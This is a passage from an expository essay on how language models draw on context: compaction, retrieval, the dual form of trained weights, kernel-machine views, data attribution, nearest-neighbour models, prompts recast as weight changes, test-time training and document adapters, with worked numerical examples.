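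Across six sets of long tasks, compaction changed Claude's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points and GPT's by between −3.3 and +4.4, depending on the threshold. GPT solved 82.4 per cent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified with compaction after every action, compared with 84.4 per cent with the full history.

Those problems are shorter than "long tasks" suggests, though. The median GPT run on SWE-bench Verified reached only 18,000 tokens without compaction, so in many runs compaction had little information to lose. On FRAMES, where each question requires facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, compaction lowered both models' accuracy at every threshold. Smaller models can fail at nearly every problem. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53 per cent to 3.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at the tightest setting, mainly because its long-winded working left too little room for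 progress between compactions.

The savings are also partly hypothetical. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction made the long tasks two to nine times cheaper, assuming that prices reflect the lower cost of short contexts. At September 2026 list prices, the tightest setting on SWE-bench Verified cut the cost of running Claude from $420 to $313 but raised the cost of running GPT from $168 to $203, because GPT read and wrote more new tokens.

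No summary of limited length can preserve everything. Belcak and colleagues imagine a model that repeatedly tosses a coin and must later report the outcome of any given toss. A summary of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can record at most about 1,660 tosses. The same counting argument limits a recurrent model. They compare such a summary directly to a recurrent model's state, and propose training models whose fixed-size state would be text in ordinary language. For the coin tosses, they suggest saving the complete conversation in a file that the model can search. The compacted context can then stay short because the details it omits are still in the file.

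### Whether the bound disappears

Current agents, which are models that act through software tools, combine all of these methods. Manheim describes how they summarise their own conversations, load instructions for particular jobs, and write notes about where to find things for themselves or other agents to read later. An agent can also start a second agent and tell it which files to load. Manheim argues that this makes parts of the environment "a latent future context window".

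A file and its copy in the context window are separate. Manheim had two programming agents, Codex and Claude Code, working on the same program. If one changes a file that the other has already read, the second keeps working from the old text until it reloads the file.

Belcak and colleagues defend short contexts by citing Alan Turing's 1930s definition of computation, which assumes that a reader takes in a bounded amount at a time and has a finite number of states of mind. But Turing's machine also has an unlimited tape to write on and as much time as it needs. Similarly, a model with a fixed window has finitely many states, but the model together with a growing collection of files has no fixed limit, as long as someone keeps adding storage.

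Suppose a lawyer wants to know which of 1,000 contracts contradict one another, and the window holds two contracts. The model can compare them all, but it has to load 499,500 pairs. If it works from summaries instead, it will miss any contradiction that depends on a clause the summaries left out. Retrieval and compaction remove the limit on the total amount of text a model can use, but they take more time or lose detail, and the window still limits how much text can directly affect one token.

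Such a collection could include an archive of 1989 newspapers, however large, and the archive would pass the look-up and removal tests. The same newspapers would largely fail both tests if the model had been trained on them, or if someone had written them into its weights afterwards.

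## Trained weights rewritten as a memory of the training data

A layer's trained weights can be rewritten exactly as a list of everything that changed them, even though training on a 1989 newspaper, for example, shifts them by tiny amounts and leaves nothing in the finished model that looks like a newspaper. In the rewritten form, the layer compares its current input with every input it received during training, much as attention compares a token with the earlier tokens of the prompt. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applied this idea to modern networks, using algebra that Aizerman and colleagues published in 1964. This equivalence is the best formal argument for counting the training data as context.

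### The weights as a running sum

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, $y=Wx$. The attention matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are linear layers, and so is much of the rest of a language model. During training, the layer receives an input $x_t$ and produces $y_t$. Later layers turn that into a prediction, and the training program computes the penalty $L$. It then works backwards to find how much the penalty would change if each number in $y_t$ rose slightly. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the $i$th number of the output, in proportion to the $j$th number of the input, so

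$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{t,i}}\,x_{t,j}.$$

Gradient descent, the basic training method, multiplies this by a small number η, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. Write $e_t=-\eta\,\partial L/\partial y_t$ for the error signal, which points in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Each step then adds $e_{t,i}\,x_{t,j}$ to $W_{ij}$. The matrix of all these products is the outer product $e_t x_t^{\top}$. After $N$ steps from the starting weights $W_0$, the layer's weights are

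$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{N}e_t x_t^{\top},$$

and its output for a new input $q$ is

$$Wq=W_0q+\sum_{t=1}^{N}e_t\,(x_t\cdot q).$$

The sum on the right is a form of attention. The query is $q$, the keys are the training inputs $x_t$, and the values are the error signals $e_t$. The attention is unnormalised because the weights $x_t\cdot q$ need not add up to one and can be negative.

Take a layer with $W_0=0$ and two training steps, $x_1=(1,0)$ with $e_1=(1,0)$, and $x_2=(0.6,0.8)$ with $e_2=(0,1)$. Adding the outer products gives

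$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $q=(0.8,0.6)$, multiplying by this matrix gives $(0.8,\,0.48+0.48)=(0.8,0.96)$. The other route takes the dot product of $q$ with each stored input, $x_1\cdot q=0.8$ and $x_2\cdot q=0.96$, and uses these values to weight the sum of the error signals, without ever forming the matrix: $0.8\,(1,0)+0.96\,(0,1)=(0.8,0.96)$. Ordinary attention would convert the same two dot products into weights of 46 and 54 per cent and return $(0.46,0.54)$.

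So when a model multiplies the vector for "Wall" in a prompt by $K$, the key it gets is a weighted sum over that layer's whole training. Irie and colleagues describe attention as retrieval on two levels, first from the training data and then from the prompt. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (Ren and Liu, 2023) uses the same algebra in reverse, treating a prompt as a change to the weights.

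### What the stored vectors are

Each stored item is a pair of vectors for one token in one layer, not a sentence. Training on "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" stores a separate pair in each layer for each token of that sentence. In all but the lowest layers, the input vector depends on the preceding text and on the weights at that point in training, so a second pass over the same sentence stores different pairs.

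The error signals are also unlike text. In the final layer, the error signal is η times the difference between the right answer (1 for the correct token, 0 for all others) and the model's probabilities. If the model already gives 9 a probability of 0.9 after "November 198", the stored value for 9 is only 0.1η. Copies of a date therefore add very little to the weights once the model has learned it.

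Irie and colleagues note that nothing is forgotten in this form, because the sum keeps a term for every step. They illustrate this with a network trained first on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothes, with the same ten output labels. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 per cent. In one case it labelled a clear 1 as a 3 after attending strongly to pictures of dresses, which also had the label 3. Removing all the terms from the clothing phase would restore the earlier weights and accuracy.

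Removing one document from the middle of training is harder, because the document changed the weights that later error signals depended on. Subtracting the document's terms therefore doesn't produce the model that training without it would have produced.

Nobody can recover the list of inputs and errors from the finished weights alone, because different lists can produce the same weights. In the worked example, inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with errors $(1,0.6)$ and $(0,0.8)$ would have given the same matrix. The list has to come from a record of the training run, and Irie and colleagues estimate that storing the inputs to one attention layer of GPT-3 would take 14 petabytes (300 billion tokens, 12,000 numbers per token, 4 bytes per number). A 12,000 by 12,000 weight matrix stored at the same precision takes about 0.6 gigabytes.

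The identity also holds for only one layer at a time, because the steps between layers aren't all linear and the query that reaches a deep layer depends on all the trained layers below it. Nor is it specific to language models. It holds for a straight line fitted to house prices by gradient descent, yet few people would say that the house sales are in the line's context. The dual form proves that the output depends on the training data and shows how, but dependence is only one of the tests for context.

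### Momentum, weight decay and Adam

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent for language models, and the usual refinements change the sum.

Momentum makes each update a running average of recent gradients. Training still adds every outer product to the weights, but spreads each one over many steps in shrinking amounts.

Weight decay multiplies all the weights by a factor slightly less than one, $1-\delta$, at every step. By step $N$, the term from step $t$ has shrunk to $(1-\delta)^{N-t}$ of its original size. With $\delta=0.00001$, a term keeps 37 per cent of its size after 100,000 steps. The remark that nothing is forgotten is therefore misleading when weight decay is used.

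Adam breaks the identity more severely. It divides the change to each individual weight by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose a step would have added the outer product of $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$, a matrix of four ones, and Adam divides the two off-diagonal entries by 2. The rows become $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$. They are not multiples of the same vector, as the rows of an outer product must be, so the matrix no longer splits into one key and one value. The divisors also depend on other recent examples. The final weights are still a sum over training steps, but they no longer form a simple memory of inputs and errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that developers train nearly all current models with AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay.

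### Looking at the attention over training examples

Irie and colleagues trained small networks with plain gradient descent, recorded every layer's inputs, and checked which ones a new input matched. For the handwritten digits, the record had 384,000 entries per layer. The strongest individual matches were often poor predictors of the network's answer. For one image of a 6, which the network classified correctly, some images of 0 scored as high as any 6 or higher. The total attention on each digit was more informative. When the network was right, the digit with the highest total matched its answer in 75 per cent of cases in the first layer and 85 per cent in the last. When it was wrong, the last-layer figure was 60 per cent.

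These figures use only the comparisons $x_t\cdot q$ and ignore the error signals, the other factor in each term. When Irie and colleagues weighted the comparisons by the size of the errors, they found no consistent pattern, perhaps because a vector's size doesn't reflect the signs of its components. So the experiment shows which training examples gave the layer inputs similar to the new example's, but not how each one affected the answer.

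They also tried two small recurrent language models. One was trained on about two million words of Wikipedia. For a passage beginning "Her principal role", about an ironclad warship, the three best matches all came from articles about other warships, at phrases such as "Her main battery" and "Her secondary armament". A passage about the singer Nina Simone, with the similar phrase "Her first hit song", was not among the top matches. The other model was trained on Aesop's fables letter by letter. Its matches for "as fast as his legs would carry him" were passages about a hare and a mule doing something "as fast as he could". But "a little distance" matched "a single day", "a single dog" and "a single drop", which share little with it except an adjective followed by a word beginning with d.

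### Whole models as kernel machines

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a bolder claim, which covers the whole model and not just one layer. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that keeps its training examples $x_i$ and answers by comparing the new input $x$ with each of them:

$$y(x)=\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)+b.$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity, and the numbers $a_i$ say how much each example counts.

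The derivation resembles the one for a single layer. Let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that training becomes a smooth movement of the weights θ over time. Write $L'_i$ for the change in the penalty when the output for example $i$ rises slightly. The weights then move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_i L'_i\,\nabla_\theta y(x_i),$$

and the output for any other input $x$ moves with them:

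$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i L'_i\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta y(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta y(x_i)\bigr).$$

The bracket is large when the same changes to the weights would move both outputs. Summing it over training gives the path kernel, Domingos's measure of similarity. The final output is the untrained model's output plus one term for each training example. For a linear model, the kernel is $x\cdot x_i$, as in the dual form. Domingos concludes that the weights are "a superposition of the training examples", and that a network in effect matches a query against all of them at once.

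In a true kernel machine, however, each $a_i$ is a fixed number. In Domingos's formula it is an average that depends on the query, as he acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find such coefficients hard to interpret and note that only the model's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. Their objection is serious because if the coefficients could depend on the query in any way, almost any function would fit the formula, even with a single training example. Domingos's coefficients are not arbitrary, but calling the model a "kernel machine" still overstates what the theorem proves.

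The learning rate is another difficulty. Domingos considers the smooth path a good approximation, but Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, measured significant errors at commonly used step sizes. They corrected the theorem by following the actual steps, which makes the trained model exactly equal to a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. For classifiers, they can merge these into a single kernel machine with fixed coefficients, provided the untrained model gives the same output for every input. A language model is a classifier of sorts, since it chooses among the tokens in its vocabulary. But Bell and colleagues tested small image models and left more complicated optimisers as an open problem.

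Domingos also argued that if networks only compare new inputs with old ones, they should fail far from their training data and may not be discovering new representations at all. Courtois and colleagues tested this by training a network to fill in closed shapes from their outlines. It reached almost 100 per cent accuracy, then failed on shapes too unlike the ones it had seen. In a one-dimensional version, they used a network that could in principle carry out the correct procedure exactly. Narrow versions never learned it unless their starting weights were already close to the solution. Wider versions did learn it, and after training on rows with 10 marked points, they had an error of about one in ten million on rows with 20. Gradient-based training produced both the failures and the successes, so a formula that covers every model trained this way is not enough by itself to predict how far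 a particular one will generalise.

### Tracing an answer to particular documents

Both formulas spread an answer over the whole training set. Someone who wants to know why a model says 1989 would rather have a short list of documents. The direct method is to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but that means a full training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training document $z$ and an answer $a$, the score is

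$$I(z,a)=\nabla_\theta L(a)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The gradients measure how the penalty on each text changes with the weights. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average penalty over all the training data curves in each direction, and so how strongly the other documents constrain the weights. Suppose the gradients are $(1,1)$ for the answer and $(2,1)$ for the document. Without $H$, the score would be their dot product, $2+1=3$. If the curvature is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the first term is divided by 4 and the score falls to $0.5+1=1.5$. A positive score means removing the document should make the answer less likely.

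The method assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with large networks. Like any test that removes one item at a time, it also has trouble with duplicates.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well influence scores work. They trained small models, the largest on 5.6 billion tokens, and then trained them again without the sentences that should have taught a particular point of grammar or fact. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they took out every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland, and some that mentioned only one. They then checked whether influence scores would pick out the removed sentences in cases that only the model trained on all the data got right.

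In a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact mentioned both names in the fact. Another 66 per cent mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the method gives very short texts higher scores. The results were better for grammar. For one construction ("There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"), up to 86 per cent of the top sentences were of the right kind. For reflexives such as "himself", the best influence method reached 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time.

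The low score for facts may not be entirely due to the method. Of the facts that Wikipedia supported, the full model got 20.5 per cent right, and the filtered model still got 17.3 per cent. Filtering even helped with some facts. Once Warsaw was no longer a competing answer, the model could correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital. So a model may infer a fact from many sentences that never state it, and an influence score that points to those sentences could be correct. For many facts, then, it may not be useful to ask which document they came from.

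Other methods follow the course of training instead of looking only at the final weights. Deng and colleagues measured how much less accurate these methods' estimates are when they assume plain gradient descent but the model was trained with AdamW, as language models usually are. They compared the estimates with real reruns that left one example out of one training step. For GPT-2 at a typical setting, the rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. Modelling AdamW properly raised it to 0.83. For a small Llama model, the same correction raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

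In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards its own answer, and slightly away from it, to see which training texts become more or less likely. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, though they still call the problem open.

Different methods also give different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Some relied on gradients, and others on the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Agreement between these families was low and varied with the task, and even methods in the same family agreed only moderately in their scores.

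### Models that consult their training text

One kind of language model does look things up in its training data when it answers. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, took a finished model with 247 million weights and ran it once more over its own training text, 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. For every position, they stored the model's vector for the text so far as the key and the actual next token as the value. To continue a new text, the nearest-neighbour model finds the 1,024 stored keys closest to its current vector. The tokens that followed in those places get probabilities according to how close the keys are, and the model mixes these with its ordinary prediction:

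$$P(\text{next})=\lambda\,P_{\text{neighbours}}(\text{next})+(1-\lambda)\,P_\theta(\text{next}).$$

Giving the neighbours a share of $\lambda=0.25$ worked best on Wikipedia. In one test passage, the next token after "For the PopMart Tour of 1997—" was 1998. The ordinary model gave it a probability of 0.50. The search found a training passage about the same U2 tour and gave 1998 a probability of 0.96, so the mixture's probability is 0.62.

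Khandelwal and colleagues measured overall performance by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that always had to choose between 16 equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 16. Looking up training examples lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it had already trained on all of that text. If its weights had stored and matched the training examples as well as Domingos's picture suggests, looking them up should have improved its predictions very little.

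A lack of room in the weights doesn't explain the gain. Khandelwal and colleagues trained another copy without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. This copy learned to predict every token of the training text perfectly, but it was much worse than the original on new text, with a perplexity of 28.59 against 17.96. Mixing its predictions with the original's improved the original's perplexity by only 0.1, while looking up the training text improved it by 1.9. Evidently, a model can memorise its training data without being able to use it for a new question.

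Looking up text can lower perplexity more than training on it does. A model trained on 100 million tokens that could look up text in a collection of 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, while the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. But the result depends on how well the model's vectors suit the text. Looking up text in a collection of books improved a Wikipedia-trained model's perplexity on new books from 34.84 to 20.47, while a model trained on books reached 11.89.

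Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer*, connect this kind of look-up with the dual form. Without the normalising step of attention, adding the retrieved neighbours has nearly the same effect as a small training step on the model's last layer, with the change lasting for only one token. However, look-up stores the next token itself, while training stores the next token minus the model's prediction. In their translation tests, fine-tuning the whole model was much better than look-up at recalling rare words from a specialised field.

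Nearest-neighbour models come much closer than ordinary ones to having their training data in context. Someone can inspect the neighbours used for an answer, replace the collection or delete a passage from it. But the collection needs an entry for every token. At the 64 bytes that Khandelwal and colleagues used for a compressed key, the keys for Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would take up 960 terabytes, and the model would have to search them for each new token. If the underlying model had also trained on a passage, deleting it from the collection would not remove its effect on the weights.

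## A prompt rewritten as a change to the weights

The dual form treats trained weights as a memory of past inputs, and similar algebra can turn a prompt into a change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a model reading a prompt gives exactly the same output as it would with no prompt but slightly different weights. The model's weights don't change when it reads the prompt. Other methods do write a document into the weights, and they show the advantages and disadvantages of storing it there instead of in the prompt.

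### The derivation

In each block of a model, attention passes its output to a small network, which starts by multiplying it by a matrix $W$. Let $x$ be the current token and $C$ the text before it. Write $A(C,x)$ for the attention output at $x$ when $C$ is present, and $A(x)$ for the output when it is absent. At this position, the network receives information about $C$ only through $A(C,x)$. A changed matrix can therefore stand in for the prompt if

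$$(W+\Delta W)\,A(x)=W\,A(C,x).$$

Subtracting $WA(x)$ from both sides leaves

$$\Delta W\,A(x)=W\bigl(A(C,x)-A(x)\bigr).$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W\bigl(A(C,x)-A(x)\bigr)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\|A(x)\|^2}.$$

Multiplying the weight change by $A(x)$ produces $\|A(x)\|^2$ in the numerator, which cancels the denominator. The formula holds whenever $A(x)$ is not zero. The weight change is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, like a single step of plain gradient descent in the dual form.

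Take $W$ as the identity matrix, $A(x)=(1,0)$ and $A(C,x)=(1,1)$. The prompt has added $(0,1)$ to the attention output, so

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, which is what the old matrix passes on when the prompt is present, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers in both cases and gives the same result.

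A real block also adds the attention output directly to the network's output. Dherin and colleagues correct for this by adding $A(C,x)-A(x)$ to the network's final bias term. They then work through the model from the first block to the last, so that each corrected block gives the next one the right input. They checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems, and the block outputs agreed to about $10^{-6}$.

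### Modern blocks and other positions

Many current models, including Gemma and Llama, have no bias term to absorb the second correction. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) shows that other parameters can absorb it. A Gemma block ends by multiplying each number in the network's output by a trained scale. If the prompt contributes 0.3 to some number and the network's unscaled output there is 0.1, raising the scale by 3 adds the required 0.3. The network's two input matrices each get a rank-one change, as before.

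Goldwaser and colleagues proved that the method works for any block that meets two conditions. For any change in the block's input, some change to the parameters must have the same effect, and for any vector, some change to the parameters must add that vector to the block's output. The blocks in Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Qwen meet both conditions. A block that forces its output to a fixed length and has no trained scale would not, but no real model uses that design.

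They tested the result on Gemma 3 1B with a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, changed the weights and compared the tokens with the model's original output. Every token matched with 32-bit numbers, but only 87.5 per cent matched with a common 16-bit format, because the method divides by numbers that can be close to zero. A more stable version of the update raised this to 100 per cent. The method also worked on Falcon and, with an image in the prompt, on a larger Gemma model. These few examples only need to check the arithmetic, since the theorem already covers every prompt that meets its conditions.

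The original proof focused on the last token of the row. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended it to every position and every block, with normalisation where most models have it. Each position needs its own change to the weights. Innocenti and Achour tested the result for a single prediction step, using a five-layer transformer that solved regression problems with two input numbers.

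### Why no fixed change replaces a prompt

Dherin and colleagues call these weight changes implicit, because the computer never carries them out, and nothing remains of them after the answer.

The change also depends on the query. Suppose that in the worked example another token has $A(x')=(0,1)$, and the prompt turns this into $(1,1)$ as well. The first $\Delta W$ has no effect on $(0,1)$, so it gives the wrong answer. One matrix can serve both tokens:

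$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

But this leaves no freedom to fit a third token. A token with $A(x'')=(1,1)$ gets $(2,2)$, whatever attention to the prompt would have produced. Attention is not linear, so we have no reason to expect $(2,2)$ to be right. In the Mars experiment, Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed the weight changes for every token, each time absorbing the prompt and the words the model had already written.

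A fixed matrix can still be a useful approximation. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact weight changes for up to 100 sample queries and looked for the single matrix that best fitted them all, which they call a thought patch. A patch fitted to only a few queries worked well on those queries and poorly on new ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. They tested a one-layer model on regression problems, so the results are little evidence about whether such a patch could capture a contract or a novel.

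### Whether the identity explains anything

Calculating $\Delta W$ requires $A(C,x)$, so someone has to run the model with the prompt before they can find the weight change that replaces it. The formula therefore can't be used to predict what a prompt will do. It also holds for a model with random weights and a prompt of gibberish, where nobody would say the model is learning. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, so the formula doesn't show where in the model the prompt has its effect. In theory, a change to the last layer alone could replace the entire prompt.

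Dherin and colleagues also describe the process as gradient descent. As the prompt grows one token at a time, $\Delta W$ changes slightly with each token, and each change is a gradient step on some loss. They concede that this is a matter of algebra, since any sequence of matrices fits the description if the loss can change at every step. But they argue that the description is still informative because each step measures how much one more token alters the attention output. They compare this measurement to experiments that remove part of a model's input to see what effect that part had.

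They support the reply with a case in which the loss is a familiar one. The model has simplified attention, without the exponential and the normalising, and weights that they chose by hand. Suppose the prompt contains one example, in which the input 2 goes with the output 6, and the query is 1. Ordinary training would fit a slope $\omega$ by reducing the squared error $\tfrac12(2\omega-6)^2$. Starting from $\omega=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

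$$\omega=0-0.1\times(0-6)\times 2=1.2,$$

so the prediction for 1 is 1.2. In the model, the query is the vector $(1,0)$ and the example has the value $(2,6)$ and the key $(-0.2,0)$. Their dot product is −0.2, and attention returns

$$(1,0)-0.2\,(2,6)=(0.6,-1.2).$$

The last layer multiplies this by $(0,-1)$ and also gets 1.2. A model can therefore carry out a step of gradient descent just by reading an example, though this doesn't prove that trained language models do so.

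Dherin and colleagues also offer experimental evidence. They fine-tuned a small transformer on the regression examples that it otherwise saw in its prompt. Fine-tuning and prompting reduced the error similarly, and the real and implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implicit changes did not settle as the prompt grew, which they suggest is one reason recurrent networks learn poorly from examples in a prompt. The identity holds for both designs, so it cannot explain why one is better. If anything explains the difference, it is the measured size of the changes, and the identity is useful because it lets researchers measure them.

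Goldwaser and colleagues, who include three of the original researchers, are more cautious. They write that expressing a prompt as a weight change doesn't imply that the model runs this learning algorithm.

### Training on the text while reading it

Test-time training changes the weights for real. The program treats the prompt as training data and updates the model as it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, limit attention to a sliding window of about 8,000 tokens and rely on the weights to carry anything older. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the procedure is as follows:

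1. The model reads the first batch of about 1,000 tokens, and the program computes the usual training penalty $\ell_t$ at each position.
2. The program averages the penalties over the batch of $b$ tokens and takes one gradient step:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac1b\sum_{t\in\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

3. The model reads the next batch with the new weights, and the cycle repeats 128 times.
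4. The model writes its answer with the final weights, and the program takes another step whenever the answer has filled a batch.

Only the small networks in the last quarter of the blocks change. Each of those blocks also has a second network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned earlier.

The starting weights have to predict well after a series of updates, whereas ordinary training looks for weights that predict well as they are. To prepare them, the program runs the whole procedure on each text during the original training and adjusts the starting weights to lower the penalties incurred along the way, which requires taking gradients of gradients. Tandon and colleagues first tried this on a toy model without any attention, which could see only the current token. The updates brought the model close to a transformer with full attention when its starting weights had been prepared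 this way, but barely helped otherwise.

They then compared models with 3 billion weights on long passages from books. The model that updated its weights predicted the next token slightly better than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. Part of this advantage appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so that part can't come from storing the text in the weights. A sliding-window model that makes no updates is a fairer comparison, and it did worst of all the models tested at 128,000 tokens. The updated weights evidently keep something useful from the older text, perhaps its subject and style.

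The updated weights do not keep the text's details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in a long text and tested whether models could retrieve it. At 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model found it in 99 per cent of cases, and the model that updates its weights found it in 6 per cent. The updating model's window of 8,000 tokens covers 6.25 per cent of such a text, so it seems to have succeeded only when the key was in the window. The sliding-window model without updates scored 7 per cent, so 128 rounds of training on the text did not improve this kind of recall.

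The method also made training take 3.4 times as long as usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, and developers do most of their training on texts of such short lengths. On texts of 128,000 tokens, training was slightly faster than usual.

### Keeping the text in the prompt as well

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, avoid the loss of detail by leaving the attention layers alone. Their method updates the last matrix of each chosen network and can start from an existing model. The model first uses the current matrix on a chunk of text, and the program then changes it:

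$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\sum_{t\in\text{chunk}}v_t\,z_t^{\top}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the matrix's input at position $t$, and $v_t$ is a target vector made from the tokens that follow. Suppose a story contains "the password is heron". At "is", the update stores the vector for "heron" with the input at that point. If "the password is" comes up again many pages later, the input will be similar, and the matrix will add some of the "heron" vector to its output, which makes that word more likely. Earlier methods often used the current token as the target, which would have stored "is" instead.

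Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base about 35 billion tokens of further training, once with these updates and once without. On RULER, the updates raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000, but lowered it from 96.6 to 96.1 at 4,000. The gains are modest, as one would expect when attention can already reach the whole text.

The updates helped more when a model could not attend to its whole context. Feng and colleagues trained models with 4 billion weights from scratch and tested them at 8,000 tokens. The updates raised a sliding-window model's score from 9.9 to 26.8, still well below the 38.1 of a model with full attention and no updates. They took little extra time or memory. The program resets the matrices at the end of each document, so the next document starts from the original weights.

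### Turning a document into an adapter

Someone who asks questions about the same manual every day would prefer to store it once. Context distillation does this by training a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with it. A model first generates questions $x$ about the document $c$, and the original model answers them with $c$ in its prompt. A copy then trains on the questions alone, with the aim of matching the original's probabilities. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the objective as

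$$\min_{\theta_c}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(y\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_c}(y\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The document is part of the condition on the left of the double bar and part of the weights on the right.

Developers usually make the copy by freezing the original weights and training a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product they add to $W$. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The implicit change for a single query has rank one, but an adapter has to work for many queries, so it usually needs a higher rank.

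Distilling every document separately is slow, so Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network to convert documents into adapters. It takes the language model's internal vectors for a document and produces an adapter in less than a second. On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, a small model with these adapters reached 82.5 per cent of its score with the passage in the prompt, about the same as when a compression program had cut the passage to 40 per cent of its length. A text of 128,000 tokens took more than 12 gigabytes of memory in the prompt and less than 50 megabytes as an adapter.

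The adapters also scored almost perfectly on a needle-in-a-haystack test with texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the model's window. But the needle was always a sentence giving a four-digit "special magic number", and the converting network had trained on the same task. It had to preserve only about 13 bits from each text and had already learned which ones. The SQuAD result is a better guide to how much of an ordinary document the adapters retain.

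*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. On documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9 per cent of tokens correctly with an adapter and 63.4 per cent without one, given the correct text before each token. If the model with the adapter had to recite a document without being given that text, at the same error rate it would make its first mistake after six or seven tokens on average. Devine and colleagues expect the adapter to be most useful when the document is also in the prompt.

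In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that combination on smaller models. They trained one adapter for each of 20 stories and 20 patient records, then deleted more and more of the document's keys and values from the model's memory. The adapter helped little when most of the document remained, and it sometimes made answers about the stories worse. Once the document was gone, the adapter raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones by about 13 points out of 100 on the stories and 15 to 21 on the records.

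Those adapters were trained on generated questions and answers. Adapters trained on the raw text did hardly better than a model without the document. An adapter may therefore be weak on any question unlike the generated ones. Newer converters have improved on Doc-to-LoRA. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports that its adapters answer questions about documents better than earlier adapters do, but still not as well as a model with the full text.

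Adapters also create practical problems. A question may need two documents, each with its own adapter. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the converter's internal codes for the documents and turns the result into a single adapter. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Latent Context Compilation*, object that a server handling many users at once works best when all of them share the same weights, and that training on one text can damage a model's general abilities.

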